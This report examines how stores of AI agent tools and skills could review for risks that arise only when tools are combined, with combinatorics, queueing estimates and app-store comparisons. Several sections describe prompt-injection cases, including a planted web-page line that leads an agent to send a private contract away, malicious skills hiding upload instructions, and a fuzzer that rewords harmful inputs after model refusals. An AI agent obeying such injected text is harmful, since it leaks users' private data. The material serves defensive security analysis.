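# Reviewing AI agent tools when risk comes from their combinations

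## Agent tools, the stores that carry them, and what review means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, often several in a row. A tool is one function the agent can call, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending an email. People routinely give a single agent tools by several unrelated authors. They find these tools in stores, which are online registries, directories and marketplaces that work much like app stores. Some stores scan their listings one at a time, but this can miss harmful combinations, because two tools that are harmless alone can do harm together. The number of possible combinations also grows far faster than the number of tools, while a review team can grow only as fast as its budget.

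### How an agent chooses and calls a tool

The common way to connect tools to an agent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools through the standard. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or code editor. It contains the language model and keeps a connection to each installed server.

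Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, describes how a tool call works. The host asks each server for its tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. A weather tool, for instance, has a one-line description and one required input, a city or zip code. The host gives the model these entries along with the user's request. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the host sends the call, the server runs it, and the result goes into the text the model is working from. The model then answers the user or makes another call. The specification calls tools "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

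Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey of 1,470 working servers, found that the largest offered 256 tools but most offered four or fewer. A user who wants an agent to do varied work will therefore usually install several.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Agent Skills, the website of the open standard for skills, describes three stages. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each available skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions. It then follows them, running the bundled scripts or opening further files as needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a PDF skill that includes a script for extracting form fields.

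A skill's instructions can also direct the agent to call other tools, which makes a skill harder to judge in advance than a tool. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classes tools as verifiable before use through their schemas, and skills as only partly verifiable. This slightly overstates how verifiable tools are, since a schema specifies the form of the inputs but not what the code does with them.

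### Two honest tools and one leaked document

Suppose a user installs two tools by different authors. The first, a file reader, takes a file's location and returns its text. The second, a web client, sends a request to a web address, with or without data, and returns the response. The user asks the agent to compare the prices in a private draft contract with those on a supplier's web page, so the agent reads the contract with the file reader and opens the page with the web client. Somebody has added a line to the page asking any AI assistant to send the contract to another address for checking. If the model treats that line as an instruction, it uses the web client again to send the private contract to that address.

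Neither author made a mistake. The file reader, which has no network access, returned a file that its user was entitled to read. The web client, which cannot open files, sent what it received to the address it was given, as web clients are meant to. A reviewer could read every line of both tools, find nothing to fix, and not know what repair to ask for. A file reader that refuses private documents is of little use to their owner, and a web client cannot fetch anything without sending an address, which can itself contain data. Programmer Simon Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a case from July 2026 in which Ayush Paul got a user's name, home city and employer out of Claude through a tool that could only fetch pages. Anthropic has since fixed that vulnerability.

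Security researchers know the pattern well. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes the file reader followed by an email sender, and notes that each operation looks legitimate and only the flow of data reveals the theft. *Mind Your Server* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every component is secure in isolation. Its attacker cannot break into the host, the model or any server, but he can plant text where an agent will later read it, and he owns an address that can receive stolen data. He cannot make a web fetcher read private files, so he depends on the user having installed another tool that can.

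The planted line is a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It can work because the user's request and the results of tools reach the model as text in the same working context, and models do not reliably separate the user's instructions from an attacker's. This matters to reviewers because it lets an outsider choose which tools the agent combines. The user in the example never wanted the contract sent anywhere, and no study of what users normally ask for would have turned up that sequence of calls. In May 2025 Willison wrote about a demonstration against the MCP server for GitHub, the site where programmers keep their code. Text in a public issue, a kind of note on a project, led Claude to expose the names of the user's private projects. The server was not malicious, but it supplied all the tools needed for the attack.

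Models have become much better at resisting such text. Willison reports a July 2026 evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Those attempts covered 72 scenarios in one product, whereas a store's items end up in many agents running many models. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which began reaching ordinary accounts in June 2026, limits outbound network requests, but OpenAI states that injected text can still appear in what ChatGPT processes. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by mistakenly choosing a bad sequence of calls.

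### Malicious items and harmful combinations

Stores also have to deal with items made to do harm. In February 2026 researchers uncovered ClawHavoc, a campaign in which attackers distributed hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub, the store for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw. A malicious skill doesn't need to contain malicious code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheets and ends with a sentence telling the agent to upload the file elsewhere for "validation".

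Yang and colleagues sort skills by intent and harm. A skill is malicious if it is designed to compromise the user, and suspicious if nobody can determine its intent. A skill with legitimate intent is risky if its behaviour could cause damage, and benign otherwise. Applying even this scheme takes judgement. An earlier study examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, but when Yang and colleagues rechecked those 157, they agreed that 95 were malicious.

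This scheme can label the file reader and the web client individually, but not as a pair. Both have legitimate intent. Single-item review, which judges one tool or skill without considering what it will be installed with, is a reasonable way to look for malicious items. Finding the leak in the example requires combination review, which judges what two or more items can do together.

Combinations of agent tools are harder to review than ordinary programs. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the call from one function to another, and a reviewer with the source code can follow the data along it. This fails for agents, as *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, because neither tool calls the other, so a standard analysis finds no link between them even with the complete source of both. The model or the user links them at run time by choosing the order of calls,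 and the data may travel through files, the state of a browser or the conversation itself. This is true even of tools that one author designed to work together. In the MCP specification's shopping cart example, one tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into its call to the tool that adds an item.

Zha and colleagues found an example in a browser-automation server with separate tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file. Each is an ordinary browser function, but when used in sequence in a test environment, they sent a file from the user's machine to a page an attacker controlled. The researchers reported the chain to the vendor of a widely used server of this kind. The vendor first considered it outside the project's security scope, then about two weeks later patched how the upload tool handles file locations. One vendor owned all three tools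 in this case. If each had a separate author, it would be even harder to decide who was responsible.

The standard's maintainers attribute the risk to the session, meaning everything an agent has available during one piece of work. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on how servers describe their tools, gives the example of an email search tool, whose safety depends on what other tools the agent has.

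### From plugins to skills

In March 2023, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside tools with plugins, which users switched on from a store inside the product. Plugins extended one company's chatbot, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, let an author write a server once for any host that supports the standard. Model Context Protocol (2024) lists as a design principle that servers should be "extremely easy to build" and makes the host responsible for maintaining security boundaries between them. An official registry opened in preview on September 8, 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

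Anthropic introduced skills on October 16, 2025, and published them as an open standard on December 18. Willison (2025) wrote *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* on the day they were introduced. Skills further reduced what authors need to know, since a skill can be a single page of instructions written without any programming.

The stores grew quickly. The table draws on the Microsoft survey, the study by Yang and colleagues, Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*, the news site gentic.news, and VoltAgent's community catalogue, *Awesome OpenClaw Skills*.

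| Store | Contents | Size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery | MCP servers | over 7,000 | 2025 | Microsoft |
| Official MCP Registry | MCP servers | 9,652 | May 24, 2026 | gentic.news |
| MCP.so | MCP servers | over 21,000 | 2026 | Nordic APIs |
| Glama | MCP servers | over 23,000 | 2026 | Nordic APIs |
| ClawHub | Skills | 5,705 | February 7, 2026 | VoltAgent |
| ClawHub | Skills | 13,729 | February 28, 2026 | VoltAgent |
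| ClawHub | Skills | at least 85,130 | later in 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | Skill files | over 4 million | 2026 | Yang and colleagues |

ClawHub gained about 380 skills a day between the two February counts, in the month ClawHavoc came to light. But raw listings overstate how much there is to review. Zha and colleagues gathered 17,972 records from GitHub and four MCP stores between April and July 2025. After they removed dead or unusable entries, servers without tools, and duplicates, 10,121 servers with a total of 90,200 tools remained.

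### How an item comes to be trusted

What a listing shows about a tool varies a good deal between stores. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry holds descriptive data about servers and manages the names under which authors publish them, so a listing is mainly evidence of who published a server. The registry's designers expect other marketplaces to copy its data and add user ratings and security scanning. ClawHub checks its skills with three automated scanners, its own and one each from NVIDIA and Tencent, and all three make errors. Yang and colleagues found that SkillsMP, by far the largest store in the table, runs no scanners.

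The installer, usually the user or a company's administrator, relies on the listing. A ClawHub listing shows the owner, published versions, download and star counts, and scan status, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. Downloads and stars indicate popularity, which does not make tools safer in combination. Anthropic advises people to install skills only from trusted sources, or else to read the bundled files first and look for code or instructions that connect to outside networks. That advice is sound for a single skill, but it would not have helped the owner of the contract.

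Whether to trust an item is mostly decided before it reaches the agent, which can judge it only by its name, its description and the fact that it is there. Model Context Protocol reports that most host applications treat installation itself as the signal of trust and draw no finer distinctions. Sometimes the agent also does part of the installer's job. Drew's *How OpenClaw Learns New Things* describes how OpenClaw can search ClawHub for skills on its own. A person may then have little part in the choice.

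### Four points at which review can happen

Review before listing has the widest effect, because one verdict applies to everyone who later installs the item. It is also the stage where reviewers know least about combinations, because the store can examine the item but not the machines it will be installed on or the other software on them.

When a tool is installed, the tools already present are known and fairly few, so someone could check the web client against the file reader. But each installer has to do this check separately, and few installers are security reviewers.

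An update can undo either verdict, since reviewers approved a particular version. Microsoft's *Plugin Marketplace*, a feature for distributing skills and MCP connections within organisations, pins each installation to one saved version of the code and leaves updates manual unless the customer chooses otherwise. Pinning helps less when a server runs on its author's own machines, because the author can change the code without sending the installer a new file. MCP also allows a server's list of tools to change. Of the 1,470 servers in Microsoft's survey, only 226 declared that their list might change.

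During use, a person or a monitoring program can see the actual calls and the data in them. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts show users a call's inputs before sending it, to prevent leaks. In the example, only someone watching at this stage could have seen that the text of the contract was about to be sent to an unfamiliar address, and they would have had to decide whether to allow the call before it went out.

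## How many combinations there are, and how many are dangerous

A reviewer of n tools has n(n−1)/2 pairs to judge, such as the file reader with the web client, because each tool can go with any of the other n−1 and this counts every pair twice. The number of sets of k tools is C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!), or "n choose k". There are 2^n sets of all sizes, including single tools and the empty set, because each tool is either in a set or out of it.

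The order of tool calls often matters too. Writing a script to disk and then running it has a different effect from running it before writing it. With n tools there are n(n−1) ordered pairs, twice the number of unordered pairs, and each set of three tools has six possible orders.

| Tools | Pairs | Ordered pairs | Sets of three | Sets of four | Sets of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 120 | 210 | 1,024 |
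| 50 | 1,225 | 2,450 | 19,600 | 230,300 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Going from 50 tools to 100 multiplies the number of pairs by about four and the number of sets of three by about eight. In general, the number of combinations of k tools chosen from n grows roughly as n^k when k is fixed. Only the last column grows exponentially, so the number of combinations to review depends heavily on how many tools a dangerous combination needs.

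Even the pairs of tools in a store are too many to check one by one. The 90,200 tools that Zha and colleagues gathered form about 4.07 billion pairs. Each new tool forms a pair with every tool already listed, so checking it against the rest takes more work as the store grows.

### The number of dangerous pairs and the chance of having one

If a fraction p of all pairs is dangerous, a collection of n tools contains C(n,2)·p dangerous pairs on average. If pairs are also dangerous independently of one another, all of them are safe with probability (1−p)^C(n,2), so the chance of at least one dangerous pair is 1−(1−p)^C(n,2). For sets of k tools, C(n,k) replaces C(n,2) in both formulas. The next table uses p = 0.001, or one dangerous pair in a thousand.

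| Tools | Expected dangerous pairs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 4% |
| 50 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 99% |
| 200 | 19.9 | over 99.99% |

The chance that at least one pair is dangerous climbs steeply at first, passing one half at 38 tools, and then levels off near 1. Between 100 and 200 tools it rises by less than one percentage point, while the expected number of dangerous pairs quadruples. If p falls tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.0001, the chance passes one half at 119 tools, only about three times as many.

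The chance that a collection contains at least one dangerous pair is a poor measure for a large review programme, because it can stay high even after reviewers block most of those pairs. Suppose reviewers of a 200-tool collection find and block 80% of the dangerous pairs. The expected number of dangerous pairs falls from about 20 to 4, but the chance that at least one remains is still 98%. A store should therefore track the number of dangerous pairs, preferably weighted by how many people have both tools. The chance is still informative for one person with ten tools.

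### Why pairs are not independent

Whether a pair of agent tools is dangerous depends mostly on what each tool can do. Pairs that share a tool are therefore related, but the formula for the chance treats all pairs as independent. The contract leak needed a tool that reads private data and a tool that sends data out. A collection with r readers and s senders has r × s such pairs. With five readers and one sender among 100 tools, there are five dangerous pairs out of 4,950, close to the one in a thousand assumed above. All five include the same sender, so removing it eliminates them all.

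In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, also circulated as *Mind Your Server*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) used a program called MCP-SEC to check 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for three capabilities that a data leak can draw on: bringing in text from outside, reading private data and sending data out. They took the servers from two public directories and a community list, keeping only those packaged to run directly. A language model proposed labels from each tool's description and input schema, and three people checked them, settling disagreements by majority vote. The program then ran the labelled tools inside Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to see whether they did what their descriptions implied. Where possible, it planted dummy secrets so that a successful read or transfer would be easy to recognise.

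The runs confirmed at least one of the three capabilities in 1,062 tools (8.7%), and some 370 servers (27.2%) offered at least one such tool. Of these tools, 487 bring in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 send data out. Only 19 have more than one capability, and two of those have all three.

The 8.7% is the share of tools with certain capabilities, whether or not they are vulnerable. It includes working email senders and ordinary file readers. The figure is probably too low. The labelling stage had flagged 5,666 tools, 46% of the total, and some of the later drop came from servers that the researchers could not run properly. About 30% of the servers needed hard-to-obtain credentials for outside services.

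The census provides a check on the assumed value of p. Its 406 readers and 190 senders form about 77,000 of roughly 75 million possible pairs, or almost exactly one in a thousand. A random draw of 100 tools from the census would contain about five such pairs on average, as the table predicts. But the chance of at least one would be 76%, not the 99% calculated by treating pairs as independent, because about a fifth of such draws contain no sender. For 50 tools, the chance would be 44%, not 71%.

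People do not install tools at random. Developers tend to build each server for one kind of job, so different capabilities tend to be on separate servers. If capabilities were distributed independently, about 15 servers in the census would both bring in outside text and read private data, but Zhao and colleagues found four. Most complete sets of capabilities therefore form across servers, where no single developer sees the whole set.

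Users pick tools that complement one another, which makes an agent more likely to have all three capabilities. Zhao and colleagues regard web fetching, file reading and email as a typical office set-up, and those three tools supply all three. By the census counts, ten servers drawn at random would supply all three about one time in five, and twenty servers about three times in five. Someone choosing servers for varied work would probably need fewer to reach the same odds.

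### Vulnerabilities that need several tools

A set of matching capabilities only makes harm possible. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) went further in *ChainFuzzer* and tried to make complete agent applications misbehave. They chose 20 popular open-source applications with 998 tools in all, about 50 each. An application with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs of tools and 230,300 sets of four.

The paper's program, also called ChainFuzzer, avoids checking every combination. It starts with the tools that could do serious damage because their inputs can reach an operation such as running a command, querying a database or contacting a network address. It found 199 of these. It then works backward from each one, linking an earlier tool to a later one if the earlier tool's output fits an input of the later tool, or if the earlier tool saves something the later one can read. A language model then removes chains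 that make no sense in a realistic task. This left 2,388 candidate chains, about 119 per application.

The next difficulty was getting an agent to follow a chain. The program wrote a request for each candidate, watched which tools the agent called, and revised the request until the agent completed the chain five times in a row. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the whole chain in 27% of runs with the first version of the request and in 95% with the revised version. The program obtained reliable requests for 2,213 of the 2,388 chains. It then put harmful test inputs into them, reworded or encoded the inputs when the model refused, and checked whether the harmful operation took place. This confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (83%) needed several tools, and testing each tool alone would have found the other 63.

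That share is partly due to the method, which looks for chains. There are also more vulnerabilities than high-impact tools, so some of those tools must account for several findings each. Many of the 302 may be different routes to the same weak tool, and restricting what that tool accepts, as Wu and colleagues recommend, could close several routes at once. In 225 of the 365 cases, the harmful input came from a hostile user, which is a serious problem for an agent that a company hosts for the public but much less of one for an agent on its owner's computer. In the other 140, it came through outside content such as web pages, files and database records.

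Zha and colleagues' scanner, SCAN-MCP, produced a much lower share: 31% of its reports described chains. The studies measured different things.

| Study | What the share is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Confirmed vulnerabilities in 20 agent applications | 83% needed several tools |
| Zha and colleagues | Reports, mostly unconfirmed, on 10,121 separate servers | 31% described chains |
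| Zhao and colleagues | Tools in a census of 1,360 servers | 8.7% had a capability that a leak can use |
| Zhao and colleagues | Servers in the same census | 27.2% offered at least one such tool |

The number of tools explains part of the gap between 83% and 31%. The servers that SCAN-MCP examined had about nine tools each on average, and nine tools form 36 pairs. An application with 50 tools has between five and six times as many places for a single-tool fault but 34 times as many pairs, so chains should make up a larger share of its faults even if its tools are no worse. SCAN-MCP also looked only for chains within one server. It would have missed the contract leak if the file reader and the web client were on different servers, as tools by different authors usually are.

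None of these percentages measures p, the share of combinations that are dangerous, so putting any of them into the formulas above would give absurd results. ChainFuzzer confirmed about 15 multi-tool vulnerabilities per application, in applications with hundreds of thousands of sets of four tools. Even a tiny dangerous share can therefore leave a developer with many vulnerabilities to fix.

### How many tools a dangerous combination needs

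The chains found so far are shorter than ten or twenty tools, a length at which no search could cover all the possibilities. SCAN-MCP searched for chains of up to four tools, and 40.5% of its chain reports involved two tools, 33.7% three and 25.8% four. ChainFuzzer's description includes no such limit, and a hand-checked sample of 200 of its candidate chains contained 740 links, or about 4.7 tools per chain.

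Those lengths may overstate how many steps an attack needs, since a chain can include steps that an attacker could skip. A data leak requires three capabilities, so it needs at most three tools, and fewer if one tool has two of the capabilities. In the contract example, the web client both brought in the planted line and sent out the document, so two tools were enough. A tool that runs any command it receives can supply all three capabilities alone.

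Software testers have studied a similar question for longer. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, that failure has a count of two. They examined 329 error reports from a data system under development at NASA and compared them with earlier studies of other software. One condition was enough to trigger 67% of the NASA failures, while 93% needed two or fewer and 98% needed three or fewer.

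Most failures in the comparison data also needed only one or two conditions. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to analyse, and testing every pair of settings would have exposed the fault in 97% of those. The most complicated fault needed four conditions to trigger it. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

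According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, most failures come from one factor or from two together, and progressively fewer from three or more. The guide calls this the interaction rule and warns that testing pairs alone can miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, still attributes nearly all failures to one to six factors, but notes that there is no guarantee of finding every defect. The same assumption has since spread to neural network testing, where predicting how a model behaves under many simultaneous disturbances remains a challenge, according to *TestifAI* (2026).

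The rule is a good reason to start testing agent tools in pairs and sets of three, but a weak reason to stop there. The factors in these studies were settings and input values in systems that mostly had one developer, and the failures were accidents, whereas an attacker can look for the rare combination that everyone else overlooked. The least reassuring result comes from the system closest to an agent, the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, which worked out operations without human help. Testing all pairs of inputs caught over 80% of two classes of planning bugs but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also warned that their approach may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and a tool chain is such a sequence.

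### Covering every combination with few tests

If a few factors cause most failures, testers can use a covering array instead of trying every configuration. A covering array is a set of tests in which every small group of factors appears in every possible arrangement. For example, three tools that are each either installed or not give eight configurations, but four tests cover all pairs: one with no tools, and one for each of the three ways of installing exactly two. For any two of the tools, these tests include both installed, neither installed, and each installed without the other.

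Few tests are needed because each one covers many pairs at once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) restates the exact minimum for components that are either on or off. N tests can cover all pairs of up to C(N−1, ⌈N/2⌉) components, where the half brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 10 components need 6 tests, 50 need 9, and 100 need 10. If some pairs are forbidden, for example because two components cannot run together, the smallest set of tests is hard to compute in general.

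For larger groups, the number of tests grows in proportion to v^t·log n, where n is the number of factors, v the number of values each can take, and t the size of the groups to cover. Adding factors requires few extra tests because n is inside the logarithm. Moving from pairs to groups of three or four requires more, because t is an exponent. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a control panel with 34 switches and about 17 billion possible settings, where 33 tests cover every arrangement of any three switches and 85 cover every arrangement of any four. Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues (2016), in *Partial Covering Arrays*, proved significantly lower upper bounds on the number of tests needed if testers can leave out a small share of the groups or arrangements.

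By the exact formula, 20 tests would cover all 4.07 billion pairs among 90,200 tools, but each tool would be present in about half of the tests, so an average test would load an agent with some 45,000 tools. If a test can hold at most m tools, it covers at most C(m,2) pairs in which both tools are present, and covering every such pair among n tools takes at least C(n,2)/C(m,2) tests. For a fixed m, this minimum grows with the square of n rather than with its logarithm. With 50 tools per test, the store would need at least 3.3 million tests.

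Covering arrays are more practical for a company that has approved 30 or 40 tools and can load them all into one agent. Even then, the agent may not use two tools together just because both are installed. If it has two email senders, for example, it may always choose the same one. In ordinary configuration testing, settings take effect as soon as the tester makes them, but a tool has no effect until the agent calls it. ChainFuzzer's 27% figure shows how often an agent departs from a chain of tool calls even when the request spells it out.

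Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) presented a version of the method for systems where the order of events matters. In its tests, every group of t events occurs in every possible order at least once, possibly with other events in between. A list of all the events and the same list reversed are enough to cover both orders of every pair. For ten events, the 2010 NIST guide reports that 14 tests cover all 720 ordered sequences of three, compared with more than 3.6 million possible orderings of all ten. Engineers used such tests on a laptop system with several peripherals, which they could plug in by hand in any order. With an agent, the model chooses the order. A tester also has to make data pass from one tool to the next, which calling the tools in the right order does not guarantee.

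A test plan that covers every pair is of little use unless someone can recognise a failure. Kuhn and colleagues say that all kinds of testing face the problem of deciding what the correct result should be. A crash is easy to see, but an agent that leaks a contract may also return a good price comparison, so someone has to check where the data went. This is why ChainFuzzer needed a separate check for each kind of harmful operation, and why MCP-SEC planted dummy secrets.

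### If an agent uses only a few tools per task

An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs of tools, but it may use only three or four tools for a given task, and four tools form only six pairs. Most of the possible pairs will probably never matter for ordinary requests, because people ask for similar things again and again. The tools often used together therefore deserve attention first.

Still, four tools are enough for a leak that needs two. Rare events also add up across a store's users. If one task in a million uses a dangerous pair of tools by accident, ten million tasks a day will produce about ten daily accidents.

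The objection is weakest when someone is interfering with the agent, because the number of tools a task needs then doesn't indicate how many the agent will call. Zhao and colleagues gave an agent routine requests that called for a single tool. For nine of the ten three-tool combinations they tried, the agent also called the other two tools and sent private data out in at least one of ten attempts. Newer models were more resistant, and in a separate test of seven models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never completed the sequence. For an agent that can still be misled, the relevant number is how many tools it has available, not how many the request needs.

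A host application can bring those two numbers closer together by offering the model only the tools that a task needs. Five tools form 10 pairs, while fifty form 1,225. Limiting servers also appears to help, since the census counts suggest that five drawn at random would supply all three leak capabilities about one time in twenty, compared with about three times in five for twenty servers. But an agent that can search a store and install new skills during a task, as OpenClaw can, can restore the combinations that the limit removed.

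## How much review a store can do

The number of items a store can review in a year depends on three quantities:

capacity = reviewers × hours per reviewer ÷ hours per item

A reviewer who works 1,800 hours a year and spends ten minutes on each item can review 10,800 items a year. Adding a second reviewer or cutting the time to five minutes per item would double that.

Yang and colleagues crawled 85,130 skills on ClawHub in 2026. Reviewing each skill once for ten minutes would take about 14,200 hours, or eight reviewer-years, which a well-funded store could afford. The same skills form about 3.6 billion unordered pairs, which would take about 335,500 reviewer-years at ten minutes each. Ten minutes is optimistic for a pair, since the reviewer has to understand both skills. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), apparently the largest analysis of skill pairs at the time, covered 1,520 ClawHub skills,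 which form about 1.15 million pairs, or 0.03% of the 3.6 billion.

### How a backlog grows

If *a* items arrive each day and reviewers clear *c*, the backlog grows by *a* − *c* items per day. It grows without limit as long as *a* stays larger than *c*.

ClawHub gained about 380 skills a day in February 2026. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 13 full-time reviewers. With only ten, the backlog would grow by about 84 skills a day and reach 30,700 after a year, and a skill submitted then would wait about three and a half months. Hiring three more reviewers at that point would stop the growth, but the thirteen could clear only about 1,700 more skills a year than arrive, so eliminating the backlog would take 18 years.

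Queues form even when a team has spare capacity, because submissions come in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average number of items waiting or under review is u/(1−u), where u is the share of capacity in use. That is 4 items at 80% of capacity, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. A store that wants short waits therefore has to leave some review capacity unused.

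No realistic team could review every pair of skills. Checking one new skill against all 85,130 already listed would take as long as reviewing the whole store once. Doing this for the 380 new skills that arrive in a day would take about 3,000 reviewer-years.

### What the large stores achieve

Apple's App Store fits the model best, because a program and a person both review every app and update before it goes live, according to Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), a filing under the EU's Digital Services Act. Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 (23%), according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It reviewed 17% more submissions than in 2024, when the total was 7,771,599, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*.

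The App Store held about 2.2 million apps, so Apple reviewed roughly four submissions for every app listed, because updates and apps resubmitted after a rejection also need review. At that ratio, ClawHub would need about 33 reviewers, not eight, to keep its 85,130 skills under review.

Apple had 687 content moderators on June 30, 2026, up from 596 a year earlier, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. If each spent 1,800 hours a year on app submissions, they would have about eight minutes per submission at the 2025 volume. This estimate is rough because the 687 include people who handle advertisements and intellectual property disputes, and may leave out some who review only unpublished apps, since Apple's filings treat moderation as starting after publication.

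9to5Mac reports an Apple spokesperson's statement that the company had processed more than 200,000 submissions a week over 12 weeks, in 1.5 days on average, and processes 90% within 48 hours. But The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* describes developers who waited from seven to more than 30 days in March 2026. Both accounts can be true, because the 10% that take longer than 48 hours amount to about 20,000 submissions a week.

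These figures measure the speed of review, not its accuracy. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, including 90,608 for fraud. All had passed review, though some had changed after approval.

Google Play, the main Android store, runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and generative AI helps its human reviewers find malicious patterns. Google reports that it blocked over 1.75 million apps that broke its policies in 2025. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* notes that this was down from 2.36 million in 2024. Google says its defences now deter bad actors. The number would also fall if the checks missed more, and Google doesn't publish the total number of submissions or reviewers alongside the figure, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

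Reviews at the Chrome Web Store, Google's store for browser extensions, normally take a few days and sometimes a few weeks, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*. They take longer for extensions that have a lot of code or ask for broad access to websites. On April 23, Benz (2026) told developers in *PSA* that a surge in submissions had lengthened the queue. Developers replied that they had been waiting for weeks. One, whose extension had 600,000 users, reported losing 12% of its subscription revenue because an urgent fix took two weeks to get through review. A backlog can therefore keep known faults, including security faults, in use while the fixes wait in the same queue as other submissions.

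Review times were back to normal by August 20, according to Bay (2026) in *Chrome Web Store updates*. Google had changed how it prioritises reviews, and it now also runs automatic installation tests before an author submits, which keeps some broken packages out of the queue. It also set a default limit of two published extensions per account, though authors can ask for more and existing extensions stay up. The limit reduces how much reaches reviewers, which can be a quicker remedy than hiring more of them when hiring takes months.

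PyPI, the main store for Python packages, publishes packages first and responds to reports afterward. In 2025 it received 3.9 million new files and handled more than 2,000 malware reports, about one for every 1,950 files. It dealt with 66% of the reports within 4 hours and 92% within 24, and the slowest took four days, according to PyPI (2025). Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, credits this work to one full-time safety engineer, a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters.

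A team this small can cope because its work grows with the number of reports rather than the number of uploads. Outside researchers do much of the searching, and PyPI's staffing doesn't count their hours. The arrangement also depends heavily on a few people being at work. PyPI (2024) shows that the time malware stayed available fell from months and days to hours and minutes, but one report took just over four days to handle because it arrived around the July 4 holiday.

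PyPI measures its response times from when somebody reports a package, but users can install the package before then. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers put password-stealing code into new versions of litellm, a popular package. The first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes after that. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Halving PyPI's response time would have shortened the time these versions were available by only about a quarter.

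### How Mozilla moved review after listing

Mozilla used to have people review Firefox extensions before it listed them. In 2016 Mozilla described waiting times as consistently good, although one developer later recalled waits of three weeks. On September 21, 2017, Mozilla's *Extension review wait times are about to get much shorter* announced that extensions built on a new programming interface, WebExtensions, would go live shortly after upload, following automatic checks. Human reviewers would look at them afterwards, starting with those that scored highest on risk factors calculated from their code and other data. Reviewers could still reject a version or remove the whole listing.

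Mozilla's stated reason was that WebExtensions were less likely to cause security or stability problems, so it could review them faster. Older extensions could change almost anything in the browser. In a comment on the announcement, the developer of a backup extension complained that the new interface did not let him read and write files or access users' saved passwords. Those restrictions also protect users from malicious developers.

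Jorge Villalobos, the product manager for Mozilla's extension store, said in reply to a comment that submissions had also increased in recent months, as developers adapted their Chrome extensions for Firefox and rewrote old ones for the new interface. He said the team had kept waiting times "somewhat stable" because the new extensions were easier to review. Mozilla therefore changed its process before the backlog became unmanageable.

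Developers got what Mozilla had promised. Automatic approval took less than a day, and one developer described publishing new versions within minutes. By October 16, few updates to old-style extensions were still waiting for review, and the *Add-ons Update* (2017) announced the end of Mozilla's monthly report on the review queues.

Several users had warned that malicious extensions would get through, as they had in Chrome's store. Soon after the change, someone found that extensions Mozilla had approved automatically contained code that used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mozilla disabled those extensions. Villalobos attributed the problem to the lack of a clear policy on mining, which was new to Firefox extensions. That is plausible, since a human reviewer without a rule against mining might also have approved them, but someone reading the code beforehand would have had a chance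 to question it. Mozilla (2018) revised its policies for extensions in March.

Some developers disliked Mozilla's switch to listing extensions before any human review. In *Approved*, a discussion on Mozilla's forum, one objected that listing an extension and then publicly rejecting it damaged both sides' reputations. Another replied that not every extension gets a human review. Mozilla has since brought back human review before approval for extensions with very large numbers of users.

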